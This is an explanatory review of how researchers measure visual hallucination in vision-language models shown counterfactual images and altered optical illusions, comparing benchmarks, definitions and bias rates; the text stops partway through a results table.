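# Measuring hallucination in multimodal chatbots shown visually deceptive images, and why the tests disagree

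## What counts as a visual hallucination, and what makes an image deceptive

Multimodal chatbots run on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. Researchers call a VLM's statement about an image a visual hallucination when the image contradicts or does not support it, and the model presents it as something seen. To measure how often this happens, they show models pictures in which the expected answer is wrong, ask a plain question about each one, and count the false answers. Published scores disagree widely, partly because the tests differ in which errors they count.

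### One test item

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested models on photorealistic side views of animals with an extra leg, such as a five-legged dog. They had an image generator draw a familiar animal and then add a leg, and they kept only the pictures in which the extra leg was plainly visible. They asked each model "How many legs does this animal have?" and required a number in reply. For the five-legged dog, models usually answer four, the number of legs dogs normally have. Three or six would also be wrong, but it would be a different kind of error, because nothing a model has learned about dogs suggests either number.

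A prior is an expectation a model has learned before it processes an image, such as that dogs have four legs. A counterfactual image shows a familiar thing altered so that the answer the prior suggests is false, such as a dog with a different number of legs. Its control image is a matched picture without the deceptive element, in this case the same dog with four legs.

Every answer to such an item is therefore correct, usual but wrong ("biased"), or something else, and the three shares add up to 100%. The bias rate is the share of all scored answers that are biased. *FREAK* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls it HalluRate, and *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the prior-following error rate.

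The split matters because low accuracy can result from counting badly or from not counting at all. Five commercial models from 2025 gave the right leg count for only 2.12% of Vo and colleagues' altered animals, although they answered every question about unaltered pictures correctly. The mean bias rate was 75.70% across all seven kinds of image in the test, including logos, flags and chessboards. If the models had simply counted badly, their wrong answers would have been spread over many numbers.

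Newer models do better, but their errors follow the same pattern. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, on 554 edited images, such as a rabbit with four ears. On average, 49.5% of answers were correct, 39.1% gave the usual count and 11.4% gave some other number. Those usual-count answers made up 77% of the models' errors. People scored 97.5% on the same images.

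### How a VLM produces a false answer

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* that most VLMs join an image encoder to a language model. The encoder is a neural network, already trained on images, that turns patches of a picture into lists of numbers. A small connecting module converts these into visual tokens, which have the same format as the tokens that stand for words. The language model takes in the visual tokens together with the question and writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each according to probabilities computed from everything before it. A few models, such as Fuyu-8B, skip the separate encoder and convert patches of raw pixels directly into visual tokens. Image-text pairs for training are far scarcer than plain text, from which the language model has learned facts such as how many legs a dog has.

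A wrong answer of "four" can arise at several points along this path. The encoder may lose the fifth leg, which is a failure of perception. The visual tokens may represent the leg, but the language model may give it less weight than its prior when picking a number. Or the question may bias the answer. For example, one item in *ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows a skateboard with its wheels edited out and asks what the wheels are made of.

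Most of the evidence suggests that errors in leg counting come from the prior. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of VLM image encoders, and it recovered the leg count with 95.26% accuracy, so the encoder output contained that information. The five commercial models don't provide the internal access this test needs, so the result applies to them only by analogy. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models attend less to the parts they should count when they give the usual answer. When the team blurred everything except those parts to make the animal harder to recognise, mean accuracy rose by 4.3 points. The gain is small, though the animal is often still recognisable as a bird in a blurred scene of legs and feathers.

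In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) added worked examples to the prompt, using pictures of other animals labelled with the correct number of legs. They reasoned that examples cannot help a model that is unable to count legs. With 16 examples, the largest model they tested, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 points on counterfactual images across five tasks and only 2.9 on ordinary ones, which suggests that it could often already see the relevant details. On counting, however, the same model lost 6.3 points on ordinary animals, so part of its gain may come from a weakened prior rather than closer attention to the image. Vo and colleagues had also tried worked examples, with different models, and found no benefit; some models' replies included doubts about whether the examples were valid. Nobody has yet shown whether the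 models or the choice of examples explains the difference.

A question's wording seems to matter less when it is neutral. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in their questions and saw almost no change, which suggests that recognising the animal is enough for a model to give the usual number. Sun and colleagues' main prompts, by contrast, state the usual fact before asking about the image. Their bias rates describe models under that pressure and are not directly comparable with rates from neutral questions.

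### Hallucination, illusion and the errors that papers count

In psychology, a hallucination is an experience that resembles perception but has no external stimulus. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) starts from this definition. In an illusion, the stimulus exists but the observer misperceives it. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a standard example, two circles of equal size look unequal because one is surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones.

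*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the distinction to VLMs. It uses "language hallucination" for "perceptions formed without relevant visual input", where the model answers from memory, and "visual illusion" for "the misinterpretation of accurate visual information", where the model fails to make out what the picture shows. An error counts as a language hallucination if the model answers correctly about an original picture and then repeats that answer for an edited version, and as a visual illusion if the model gets the original wrong. By this rule, answering "four" for the five-legged dog is a language hallucination if the model got the ordinary dog right. The rule is sensible but can misclassify errors, because a model whose encoder missed the fifth leg would also repeat its answer.

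The terms are also easy to confuse, because an optical illusion need not cause a "visual illusion" in this sense. Vo and colleagues drew versions of the Ebbinghaus figure in which the two circles really do differ in size. A model that still calls them equal is reciting the well-known answer, not being fooled by the image as a person would be. *Defining and Quantifying Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Rawte, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses "visual illusion" differently, for one of eight categories of captioning error. Its example is a skateboarder whom a model described as a surfer. The other categories include misnamed people, misread text and wrong counts.

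Definitions of hallucination itself differ just as much. Bai and colleagues count only text that does not match the image, whether in its objects, their attributes (including counts) or their relations. They note that studies seldom penalise omissions, since people mind a false detail more than a missing one. Chen and colleagues also include conflicts with world knowledge, such as mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) targets fluent claims that lack support.

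Tests differ in which wrong answers they count as hallucinations. Zhou and colleagues count every incorrect response, because they designed their questions to induce hallucinations. HalluRate counts only errors that match common sense. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) is stricter and counts a false answer only if the model has also identified the true reading of the picture, which excludes plain failures of recognition.

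These choices change the results, as the table shows with two rates computed from the same answers. The tests use different images and prompts, so models can be compared directly only in the two rows from Yin and colleagues.

| Test and model | Correct | Rate if every other answer counts | Rate if only usual but wrong answers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzahrani and colleagues, mean of 16 models | 49.5% | 50.5% | 39.1% |
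| Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 | 46.7% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Yin and colleagues, InternVL3-78B | 39.3% | 60.7% | 48.8% |
| Yin and colleagues, Phi-4-multimodal | 33.3% | 66.7% | 42.1% |

Phi-4-multimodal, a small model, makes more errors than InternVL3-78B but fewer errors of the usual kind, so which one hallucinates more depends on how hallucination is defined.

### What "confident" means

Papers often describe these errors as confident; Guan and colleagues write of "overconfident yet erroneous assertions". In most tests, "confident" means only that the model stated something false without hedging. Sun and colleagues make this explicit by scoring noncommittal replies as "other" rather than biased. Only 2.0% of GPT-5's answers on counterfactual images were scored as "other", so the model nearly always gave a definite answer. But many test formats leave little room to express doubt. When a prompt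 demands a single number, the answer will look confident even if the model is uncertain.

To measure confidence properly, researchers need to read the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, which they can do reliably only with models whose internals are open. Yin and colleagues did this for multiple-choice questions that models got wrong on the altered picture, comparing the probabilities with those for the ordinary picture. With the altered picture, the usual answer lost 11% on average, and the correct option gained far more than the remaining two. The edit had shifted the models toward the correct answer, but not enough to change their choice. A model that answers "four" can thus still give "five" a real chance without showing it in the text of its answer.

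### How researchers make an image deceptive

In the first tests, in 2018, researchers compared image captions with the objects in each picture and did not try to deceive the models. CHAIR uses this comparison to score the share of mentioned objects that are not there. By 2023, the POPE benchmark used yes/no questions about whether an object was present, and HallusionBench included pictures that experts had edited by hand. Yin and colleagues report that current models score close to the maximum on POPE, which helps explain why researchers built counterfactual test sets in 2025 and 2026.

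Test builders now have four main ways to make an image deceptive:

- They edit a familiar thing so that the usual answer is false, as with the five-legged dog.
- They use optical illusions, either in the classic form or redrawn so that the famous answer no longer holds.
- They add misleading text to the picture, for instance the word "Adidas" on a shoe logo with four stripes instead of three, which lowered counting accuracy by 2 to 6 points in Vo and colleagues' test.
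- They search through many candidate images for those that a particular model gets wrong, whether or not a person would find anything odd in them.

Only a control image can show that the deceptive element caused the error. If a model also miscounts the legs of an ordinary dog, its expectation that dogs have four legs does not explain the error. Wang and colleagues made their ordinary pictures with the same image generator as the altered ones, so that a synthetic look could not account for the difference in results.

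A perfect score on the control images doesn't prove that a model counted, because counting and remembering both give "four" for an ordinary dog's legs. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of all 16 models on Alzahrani and colleagues' ordinary images, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the edited ones, where the open-weight Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6%. To separate counting from remembering, Wang and colleagues added abstract pictures that require the same visual operation but have no usual answer to remember. If a model passes on those and fails on the three-legged peacock, it can do the task, but something about the peacock interferes.

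## Editing pictures of familiar things so that the usual answer is wrong

Most builders of counterfactual test sets now follow much the same procedure as the one behind the five-legged dog. Alzahrani and colleagues used it to build CounterCount, and one of their cats shows the steps:

1. Choose a familiar subject with a property that people strongly expect. Cats have one tail.
2. Make or find a normal picture. The team had Google's image generator Nano Banana draw a photorealistic cat.
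3. Change one detail. The same generator added two tails and kept the viewpoint, lighting and background.
4. Have a person check the result. If the extra tails were unclear or the picture looked wrong, the team generated the pair again.
5. Write a question that hints at neither answer, such as "How many tails does this cat have?"
6. Ask the same question about the normal picture, to confirm that the model knows the subject and understands the task.

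Besides CounterCount, the main tests built this way are VLMBias, by Vo and colleagues, and FREAK, by Yin and colleagues. They differ at almost every step, and some of these differences affect the scores.

### Choosing what to change

The property has to be one that people and models both expect. Vo and colleagues chose their animals from a list of 100 well-known ones written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Yin and colleagues used a wider range of subjects, starting with the 1,000 category labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and having language models add about 1,500 other things, such as landmarks, branded products and foods. For each one, a language model proposed changes that would contradict reality: a different number of parts, a different colour or shape, a missing or foreign part, or an arrangement that goes against everyday experience, such as a projector facing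 away from its screen.

They dropped changes that only an expert would notice. Few people know, for example, that a frilled shark has six gill slits and a great white has five. People who build these tests can also be wrong about what is normal. In their instructions to a language model, Yin and colleagues used a six-armed starfish as an example of an impossible picture, but some starfish have six or more arms. A model that reports six arms in such a picture hasn't had to overcome a strong prior.

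An edit can also change what the pictured thing is. Vo and colleagues criticise an earlier test, ViLP, for showing horses with humps and asking which animal stores fat in its humps, since a horse with humps is arguably no longer a horse. Counting questions mostly avoid this problem, because the number of legs in a picture of a five-legged dog is the same whether or not the animal still counts as a dog.

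VLMs count large numbers of objects badly even when prior knowledge doesn't suggest an answer, so Alzahrani and colleagues kept most of their counts small. When Vo and colleagues added or removed one star or stripe on national flags, five models from 2025 answered 9.25% of the questions correctly. The 16 models in CounterCount averaged 78% on its flags, which include a Japanese flag with two red circles. Some of the gap comes from newer models, but one extra stripe in a flag full of stripes is also harder to find than a second red circle.

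### Why builders edit a normal picture instead of generating a strange one

HallusionBench uses pictures altered by hand, which gives good control but takes too long for a large test. Other test sets, including WHOOPS and PhD, use pictures that a text-to-image generator made from written descriptions of strange scenes. Yin and colleagues found two faults with this approach. Language models soon repeat themselves when asked for strange scenes, and image generators tend to draw the normal version anyway because they were trained on so few examples of the strange one. Vo and colleagues ran into the second problem when they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo. It often drew the usual four, so the tool used to make the test has much the same weakness as the models being tested.

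Generate-then-edit works around this weakness because the image generator only has to draw something common, and a separate model then alters a small part of the picture. Yin and colleagues write each item as an object O, a correct description A of one of its attributes, and a description W that contradicts common sense. The generator F makes a normal picture, P = F(O, A), and the editing model E turns it into the counterfactual image E(P, W). The normal picture P also serves as a control image.

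Image-editing tools also make mistakes. Some of the edited pictures lacked the change that Yin and colleagues had asked for, so people had to screen them all. Vo and colleagues ended up with 91 usable animals: 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. For flags, chessboards and other simple patterns, they drew the pictures with code instead of using a generator, because code guarantees the right number of stars or squares.

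### Checking the picture and asking the question

The person checking an edited picture should ideally not know the intended answer, because someone who knows that a dog has a fifth leg will usually find it. Wang and colleagues had two annotators label each picture without knowing the intended label, and kept the picture only if both chose that label. Yin and colleagues' screeners checked that each picture looked realistic and that the change was easy to identify. They also rejected changes that came up too often, so that the test wouldn't have too many animals with the wrong number of legs.

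The question should not favour either answer. Vo and colleagues used two neutral wordings for each picture, then tested the effect of also naming the subject, for example "this Sudoku puzzle" instead of "this puzzle". Naming the subject lowered mean accuracy across two models from 18.42% to 13.67%. The largest drop was on chess pieces, where o4-mini fell from 44.10% to 15.62%. Accuracy on animal legs did not change, which fits Alzahrani and colleagues' finding that "parrot" and "animal" give almost the same result. But accuracy on the leg questions could hardly have fallen, because the two models got almost none of them right even with the neutral wordings.

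FREAK's prompt warns models that the question may be confusing and the image "uncommon". This probably helps them a little, since a similar warning raised accuracy on CounterCount by 4.3 points.

The last step, asking about the unedited picture, is needed because a model may fail on the edited one if it doesn't recognise the subject or can't follow the question. Such a failure isn't evidence about the model's priors. Sun and colleagues use the original picture as an "answerability check". Vo and colleagues asked their five models identification and counting questions about 66 unedited pictures, and the models made no mistakes. Yin and colleagues ran the check on a subset of FREAK with four open-weight models, which scored between 86% and 94% on the normal pictures and between 34% and 44% on the edited ones. The edits account for most of that fall, but the models would have missed some of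 these questions anyway.

### VLMBias: seven subjects, 2025

VLMBias has 1,392 images, made from 464 distinct pictures at three sizes each. In 2025 Vo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They averaged 17.05% accuracy on the test images, from 13.88% for GPT-4.1 to 20.25% for o4-mini. Image size made little difference, with mean accuracy of 15.43% at the smallest size and 18.28% at the largest.

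| Subject | What the team changed | Distinct pictures | Correct | Usual answer | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 91 | 2.12% | 94.14% | 3.74% |
| Car and shoe logos | A stripe, ring or similar feature | 69 | 6.13% | 92.99% | 0.88% |
| National flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 40 | 9.25% | 88.92% | 1.83% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 48 | 26.25% | 67.92% | 5.83% |
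| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 28 | 2.26% | 93.45% | 4.29% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 56 | 22.44% | 43.45% | 34.11% |
| All seven, with optical illusions | | 464 | 17.05% | 75.70% | 7.25% |

The overall mean somewhat overstates how well the models counted because it includes the optical illusions, which use yes/no questions and on which the models scored about as well as guessing would. Across the other six subjects, the models averaged 11.4% correct and gave the usual answer 80.1% of the time.

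The models were also more accurate when the detail was easier to see. They got 17.57% of shoe logos right but only 0.44% of car logos, which take up a small part of the picture. They did better on stars, which are spaced apart, than on stripes, which touch each other.

The team then used a segmentation tool to isolate the objects in photographs from their backgrounds, and code to remove or change the surroundings of the drawn patterns. Mean accuracy rose by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and the share of usual answers fell by 40.58 points. Vo and colleagues conclude that familiar surroundings make the model more likely to give the usual answer.

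Two newer models added later in 2025, Grok-4 and GPT-5, scored 17.71% and 30.72%. Much of GPT-5's lead came from chess pieces, where it scored 84.72%, but it scored only 4.76% on animal legs.

### FREAK: more kinds of detail, March 2026

A model could fail VLMBias because of a problem specific to counting. FREAK, which came out in March 2026 with scores for models from 2025, also tests other details. Its 1,786 images and 1,799 questions cover six tasks: detecting whether a part is present, counting, describing attributes such as colour and shape, reading text, judging position, and drawing an inference from the picture. Some questions belong to more than one task.

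Of these questions, 799 are free-form and 1,000 are multiple-choice. Each multiple-choice question offers the correct answer, the usual but wrong answer, another wrong answer written by a language model, and "The correct answer is not listed". The last option is never correct, but it lets a model reject the usual answer without finding the right one. Choosing it counts as a wrong answer but doesn't raise the model's bias rate.

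GPT-4.1 scored 42.01% overall and gave the usual answer 44.54% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 45.49%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 29.85%. Untrained students scored 86.71%. Counting was the hardest task for nearly every model. GPT-4.1 got 48.24% of attribute questions right but only 19.45% of counting questions, although more than 90% of the counting questions involved fewer than six items.

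FREAK shows that models also give the usual colour, position or word when an edited picture shows a different one, so the problem extends well beyond legs and stripes.

### CounterCount: newer models, September 2026

CounterCount also tests counting but covers far more subjects. Its 554 pairs of normal and edited pictures span 379 subjects in 17 categories, and the edits include giraffes with five heads and cars with six wheels. The results in its current version date from about September 2026. Mean accuracy across the 16 models was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, and every model did worse on the edited pictures.

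Its newest models came out in the summer of 2026. On the edited pictures, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored lower than two open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). These scores come from runs with reasoning switched off, so they don't show the models' best performance.

Wang and colleagues (October 2026) tested recent open-weight models without giving them worked examples. Gemma-4-31B answered 75.2% of the main questions correctly, and Qwen3.5-27B answered 44.1%. More than half of those questions are about ordinary pictures, so accuracy on the edited pictures alone could be much lower.

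CounterCount also found that models miss removals more often than additions. Models gave the usual count in 64% to 67% of cases when the edit removed something, such as one leg of a four-legged animal, and in 22% to 36% when it added something. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook than an extra one, and that models fill in the part that is usually there.

The usual answer may be reasonable for some of the removals, because in a side view a viewer can take a missing leg to be hidden behind the body. CounterCount's questions also ask how many legs an animal has, not how many are visible. But people got nearly all of the edited pictures right, so few of them can have been that ambiguous.

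The evidence on model size is mixed. Vo and colleagues found that larger open-weight models gave the usual answer more often. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL did so 67.94% of the time, compared with 52.56% for the 7-billion version. They suggest that models that know more about the world have stronger priors. In CounterCount, larger models did better and gave fewer usual answers in every open-weight family except Gemma-3. In newer families, something else that improves with size seems to outweigh any such effect of knowledge.

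### Do the errors show reliance on a prior, or an inability to count?

The main argument that models rely on a prior is that their wrong answers cluster on the usual number. In CounterCount's multiple-choice questions, one of the three wrong options is the usual count, so a model that picked wrong options at random would choose it a third of the time. Models chose it in 77% of their errors. The pattern held when models had to supply the number themselves. They gave the usual count in 39.3% of all answers, which is 74% of their errors.

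Poor counting scatters the errors only if the model sees the legs and loses track of them. A model that can't make out the fifth leg will also answer four, because that is the best guess about a dog whose legs are unclear. Errors that cluster on the usual answer therefore show that models rely on the prior, but not that they could see the evidence against it. The very low score on car logos, for example, could come from emblems too small to make out.

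Better evidence comes from varying the strength of the prior. In CounterCount, models got 82% of the edited houses right and gave the usual count for only 9%. One of those edits gives a cottage three chimneys, which is not very unusual. For insects, spiders and other crawling creatures, models got 20% right and gave the usual count for 73%. This pattern would be expected if the prior caused the errors, although many thin legs are also harder to count than chimneys.

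Models did badly on pictures with none or one of something, which should be the easiest if counting ability were the only problem. Most of these pictures were made by removing something, and models usually answered with the number that would normally be there. For example, difficulty with counting can't easily explain why a model reports two cheeks on a Pikachu that has none.

Other results show that poor counting is part of the problem. Accuracy on CounterCount's edited pictures fell steadily, from 69% for counts of two to 20% for counts of seven or more. Accuracy on the normal pictures did not decline this way, because the usual number is always correct there.

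The results on FREAK's counting questions are similar. GPT-4.1 gave the usual answer to 46.20% of them and some other wrong answer to 34.35%, so the usual answer accounted for only 57% of its counting errors, compared with 74% of its errors on questions about attributes.

VLMBias's patterned grids remove the influence of world knowledge. Vo and colleagues invented the patterns, in which the number of dots or tally marks per cell rises towards the centre, so no model can have memorised them. They then changed one cell and asked models about it. Only 22.44% of answers were correct. In 43.45%, the models gave the number that would fit the pattern, so an expectation picked up from the same picture can mislead a model much as a learned one does. In the remaining 34.11%, they gave a different wrong number, which looks like miscounting.

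Removing the background cut how often models gave the usual number by about 41 percentage points, but correct answers rose by only 21 points. Other wrong answers accounted for the rest, rising from 7.25% to 26.74%. Cutting an object out also makes its details easier to find, so some of the gain in correct answers may come from better visibility rather than a weaker prior.

Models may also differ in how well they can count once they stop giving the usual answer. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini two labelled examples and told it that the animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of its answers that gave the usual number fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30% because it still miscounted. GPT-4.1 reached 60.81% accuracy with the same help, so its prior had been hiding a fair ability to count legs, which o4-mini mostly lacked.

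A control task with no familiar subject can test whether a model's errors come from its prior expectation of the usual answer. Vo and colleagues gave a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, pictures of either four or five plain rectangles. It got 65.52% right, against 49.71% for animals with four or five legs, where guessing would give 50%. The familiar animals lowered its accuracy, but it was also poor at counting rectangles. Wang and colleagues report high accuracy for larger models on their own abstract pictures, which makes the prior a more likely cause of those models' errors on familiar subjects.

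Vo and colleagues also showed their five commercial models the original and edited animal side by side and asked whether both had the same number of legs. The models answered "no" only 11.76% of the time. Because "no" was the right answer for every pair, this result could reflect either a prior about leg counts or a general habit of answering "yes". Including some pairs of identical animals would have distinguished the two.

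The results suggest that models miscount small numbers of very familiar things mainly because they rely on prior expectations. Weak counting or weak visual perception plays a large part in errors on larger counts, fine details and unfamiliar patterns, and a low score alone can't distinguish these weaknesses from reliance on prior expectations.

### Could the pictures themselves be at fault?

Edited pictures might contain flaws that confuse models, such as smeared textures or a leg that merges into the background. But such flaws probably don't explain the models' errors in general. The flags and boards in VLMBias were drawn exactly with code instead of an image generator, and models did about as badly on them as on photographs.

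Yin and colleagues checked whether flaws peculiar to one image-editing model affected their results. They remade the edited pictures for 114 multiple-choice questions with two other editing models. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in most cases and by about four at most, but 13% to 20% of individual answers changed with the editor. A score based on one editor's pictures is therefore a fair guide to a chatbot's overall accuracy, but a single answer is weak evidence of it. The experiment can't rule out flaws that all three editors share.

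Vo and colleagues found little sign that models do better or worse on pictures from their own company's generator. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 both gave the usual answer for every animal that Gemini 2.0 Flash had drawn, and o4-mini did so for 97.25% of them.

Moondream-2B, a small model trained to mark each item it counts with a point on the image, got 74.36% of the altered animals right, while the five commercial models got almost none. The extra legs were therefore visible in most of the pictures. People's scores also support the view that the changes were visible in the animal pictures and in CounterCount. The evidence is weaker for FREAK, where people missed about one question in eight, but that much ambiguity can't explain the gap of about 40 points between people and the best model.

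Editing flaws can also make models look more capable than they are. The classifier that recovered leg counts from an image encoder's output is the main evidence that VLMs encode the fifth leg and then ignore it. But the images of five-legged animals in that experiment seem to have gone through an editing step that the four-legged ones skipped. If so, the classifier may have learned to recognise traces of editing rather than legs. It did even better on the rectangles, at 99.42%, which shows that the encoder can distinguish four simple shapes from five, but not that it does so for legs. A fairer test would also run the four-legged images through the editor, changing something other than the legs.

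## Using optical illusions, and separating seeing from remembering

The answer a model remembers from training is wrong for the five-legged dog but usually right for a famous optical illusion. Books and websites that show the Ebbinghaus figure also explain that its two unequal-looking circles are the same size, so a VLM trained on them can answer "the same" without comparing the circles.

Vo and colleagues confirmed that five models from 2025 knew the six illusions in VLMBias. When shown each illusion, every model could name it, state the question people usually ask about it and give the correct answer. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) adds that nearly all the illusion-like pictures in training data are genuine illusions. Training therefore does little to teach a model to check whether the effect is really there.

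### Altering the figure so that the famous answer is wrong

To catch models that only repeat the textbook answer that the two central circles in the Ebbinghaus illusion are equal, researchers usually redraw the circles so that they differ in size. A model that relies on the memorized answer will then be wrong.

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) ran an early version of this test. It took ten well-known illusions and made a non-deceptive counterpart of each, such as arrows whose shafts have very different lengths, or an ordinary duck in place of the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini each treated most of the ten counterparts as illusions. When the prompt misleadingly began "In the following visual illusion", they did so for all or nearly all of them. The models also reported illusions in some of the simplified control images. With only ten pictures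 of each kind, the study shows that the error exists but gives only a rough idea of how common it is.

VLMBias has a larger set, with 132 distinct drawings of six illusions. Half are originals, for which the famous answer is correct, and half are altered so that the correct answer reverses. The five models averaged 50.87%, which is close to chance, but they got 78.02% of the originals right and only 23.74% of the altered figures, so they weren't guessing. GPT-4.1 gave the famous answer to 92% of the originals and 95% of the altered figures, so altering the picture barely changed its answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did better on the altered figures (65.91%) than on the originals (42.68%) because it leaned towards the other answer. It gave the famous answer to 43% of the originals and 34% of the altered figures, so it also barely distinguished between them.

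An average over both kinds of figure hides such leanings. *Beyond Shortcuts* (2026) includes a leaderboard from DataCV 2026, a contest on original and altered illusions. Two teams had averages less than two points apart, but one scored 83.33% on originals and 34.76% on altered figures, while the other scored 54.76% and 59.52%.

A model could also fail on altered figures because it can't see the difference in size. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested this with VI-Probe, a set of 27 illusions with graded alterations. They also drew each figure without its inducing elements, the parts that cause the illusion, such as the outer circles in the Ebbinghaus figure. They asked both whether the two circles were the same and whether they were different, and counted an item as correct only if both answers were right. The Ebbinghaus results show how the versions work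 together:

| Model | Equal circles, outer circles present | Unequal circles, outer circles present | Unequal circles, outer circles removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 0% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 96% | 95% |

GPT-5 usually reported the difference in size when the outer circles were removed, but never when they were present. When the team removed the central circles instead, GPT-5 still reported two equal circles every time, which is a visual hallucination under any definition. Haiku 4.5 never got the original right, perhaps because the outer circles misled it, as they mislead people, or because it tends to answer "different" when they are present.

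Across all 27 illusions, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 87.27 points between original and altered figures, from 91.72% to 4.45%. On plain versions without the inducing elements, it fell by 44.31 points, from 96.55% to 52.24%. Sun, Li and colleagues divide the first drop by the second to get an "illusion multiplier", here 1.97. A value well above 1 suggests that the familiar figure lowers accuracy by more than the difficulty of seeing the change would explain. But GPT-5 also missed many of the changes in the plain figures, so memory explains only part of its failure. The graded results are harder to interpret, because accuracy on the plain figures generally fell as the alterations grew, even though larger differences should be easier to see.

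### Collecting illusions that models don't already know

Shahgir, Sayeed and colleagues (2024) tried to stop models from answering *IllusionVQA* from memory. They gathered more than 3,500 pictures from the web and dropped those that GPT-4V, then a leading model, could recognise and describe accurately. This and other checks left 374 pictures. The team wrote multiple-choice questions about them in 12 classes, including impossible objects, hidden figures and misleading photographs. The wrong options include the most likely misreading of each picture and false descriptions written by models. A second task has 1,000 images, each showing two drawn objects side by side, and the model must locate any object that could not exist in three dimensions.

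Given worked examples, GPT-4V scored 62.99% on the 435 test questions and 49.7% on the second task, while people scored 91.03% and 100%. The filter removed only illusions that GPT-4V remembered in early 2024, and later models may have learned the remaining ones too. IllusionVQA has no matched altered versions that would show whether they have. Vo and colleagues cite a score of 71.49% on IllusionVQA for o4-mini, which got only 12.12% of their own altered illusions right.

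Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IllusionBench+*, collected 1,051 images of five types:

- 597 photographs of real scenes that are easy to misread, such as a man who seems to drink from a giant can that is really just closer to the camera
- 245 ordinary pictures with no illusion, to catch models that report one everywhere
- 164 classic illusions
- 26 Ishihara plates, the dotted images that opticians use to test colour vision
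- 19 "trap" images, which are classic illusions altered so that the usual explanation no longer applies.

GPT-4o scored 80.59% on the true/false questions overall and 76.53% on those about classic illusions, but only 50% on those about trap images, where people scored 100%. The set has only 19 trap images, which is too few for a precise estimate. They make up under 2% of the set, so a model could fail all of them and still have a good overall score.

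### Watanabe's instruction ladder

None of these tests shows why a model gives the answer a fooled person would give. It might in some sense see the line as longer, or it might recognise the figure and repeat what people say about it. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tried to separate the two by varying the drawing and the question together.

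Watanabe drew 25 illusions with code, each in three versions. The normal version is the illusion itself. The reversed version swaps the elements that cause the illusion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, fins at the ends of two equal lines make the top line look longer, and swapping the fins makes the bottom line look longer instead. The control version leaves these elements out, so the two lines look equal, as they are. Each version has four renderings with different colours, sizes and positions, which makes 300 images. For 11 of the illusions, two of the four control renderings contain a real difference of 10%, to check that a model can detect one.

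Watanabe asked about every image with eight wordings, the rungs of the ladder. For the Müller-Lyer lines they run as follows:

| Rung | Content of the prompt |
|---|---|
| False fact | Says that one line, on the side opposite the illusion, is slightly longer, then asks which looks longer |
| Neutral | Asks which line looks longer |
| Warning | Adds a warning not to be fooled by appearances |
| Physical fact | Asks which line is actually longer |
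| Illusion | Says that the figure is an illusion, then asks which line looks longer |
| Kind | Says that it is an illusion of length, then asks the same |
| Name | Names the Müller-Lyer illusion, then asks the same |
| Truth | Says that the lines are equal, then asks which looks longer even so |

The models were Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with thinking (reasoning before the answer) off and on. Watanabe wrote three paraphrases of every prompt and ran each one 16 times per image. This produced 115,200 answers for each of the four combinations of model and thinking setting, or 460,800 in total.

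The share of illusion answers alone can mislead. A model that tends to answer "top" will name the illusion side in half the drawings even if the illusion has no effect on it. For the 13 illusions where the answer names a side, Watanabe therefore uses a direction measure, D, which is the number of answers that name the illusion side divided by the number that name either side, over the normal and reversed images together.

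Suppose a model gives 100 answers about each version of the Müller-Lyer lines. For each version, it names the illusion side 70 times and the other side 10 times, and says "same" 20 times. Then D = 140 / (140 + 20) = 0.875. A model that always says "top" would name the illusion side in every answer about one version and in none about the other, so its D would be 100 / 200 = 0.5. Because D leaves out every "same", it shows which side the model favors when it names one, but not how often it reports an illusion. For example, a model that said "same" 195 times out of 200 and named the illusion side the other five times would have a D of 1.

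The other 12 illusions have yes/no questions, such as whether lines look straight. For these, Watanabe subtracts the share of illusion answers on control images from the share on normal and reversed images, and calls the result the stimulus effect, Δ. If a model answers that the lines look curved 90% of the time for the illusion and 5% of the time for the control, Δ is 0.85. If it gives that answer every time for both, Δ is 0, because the illusion made no difference to its answers.

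### What the two Claude models answered

The wording of the question changed the results far more than anything the models learned about the illusion.

| Model and setting | Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | Illusion answers about appearance, after hearing the truth | D after hearing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
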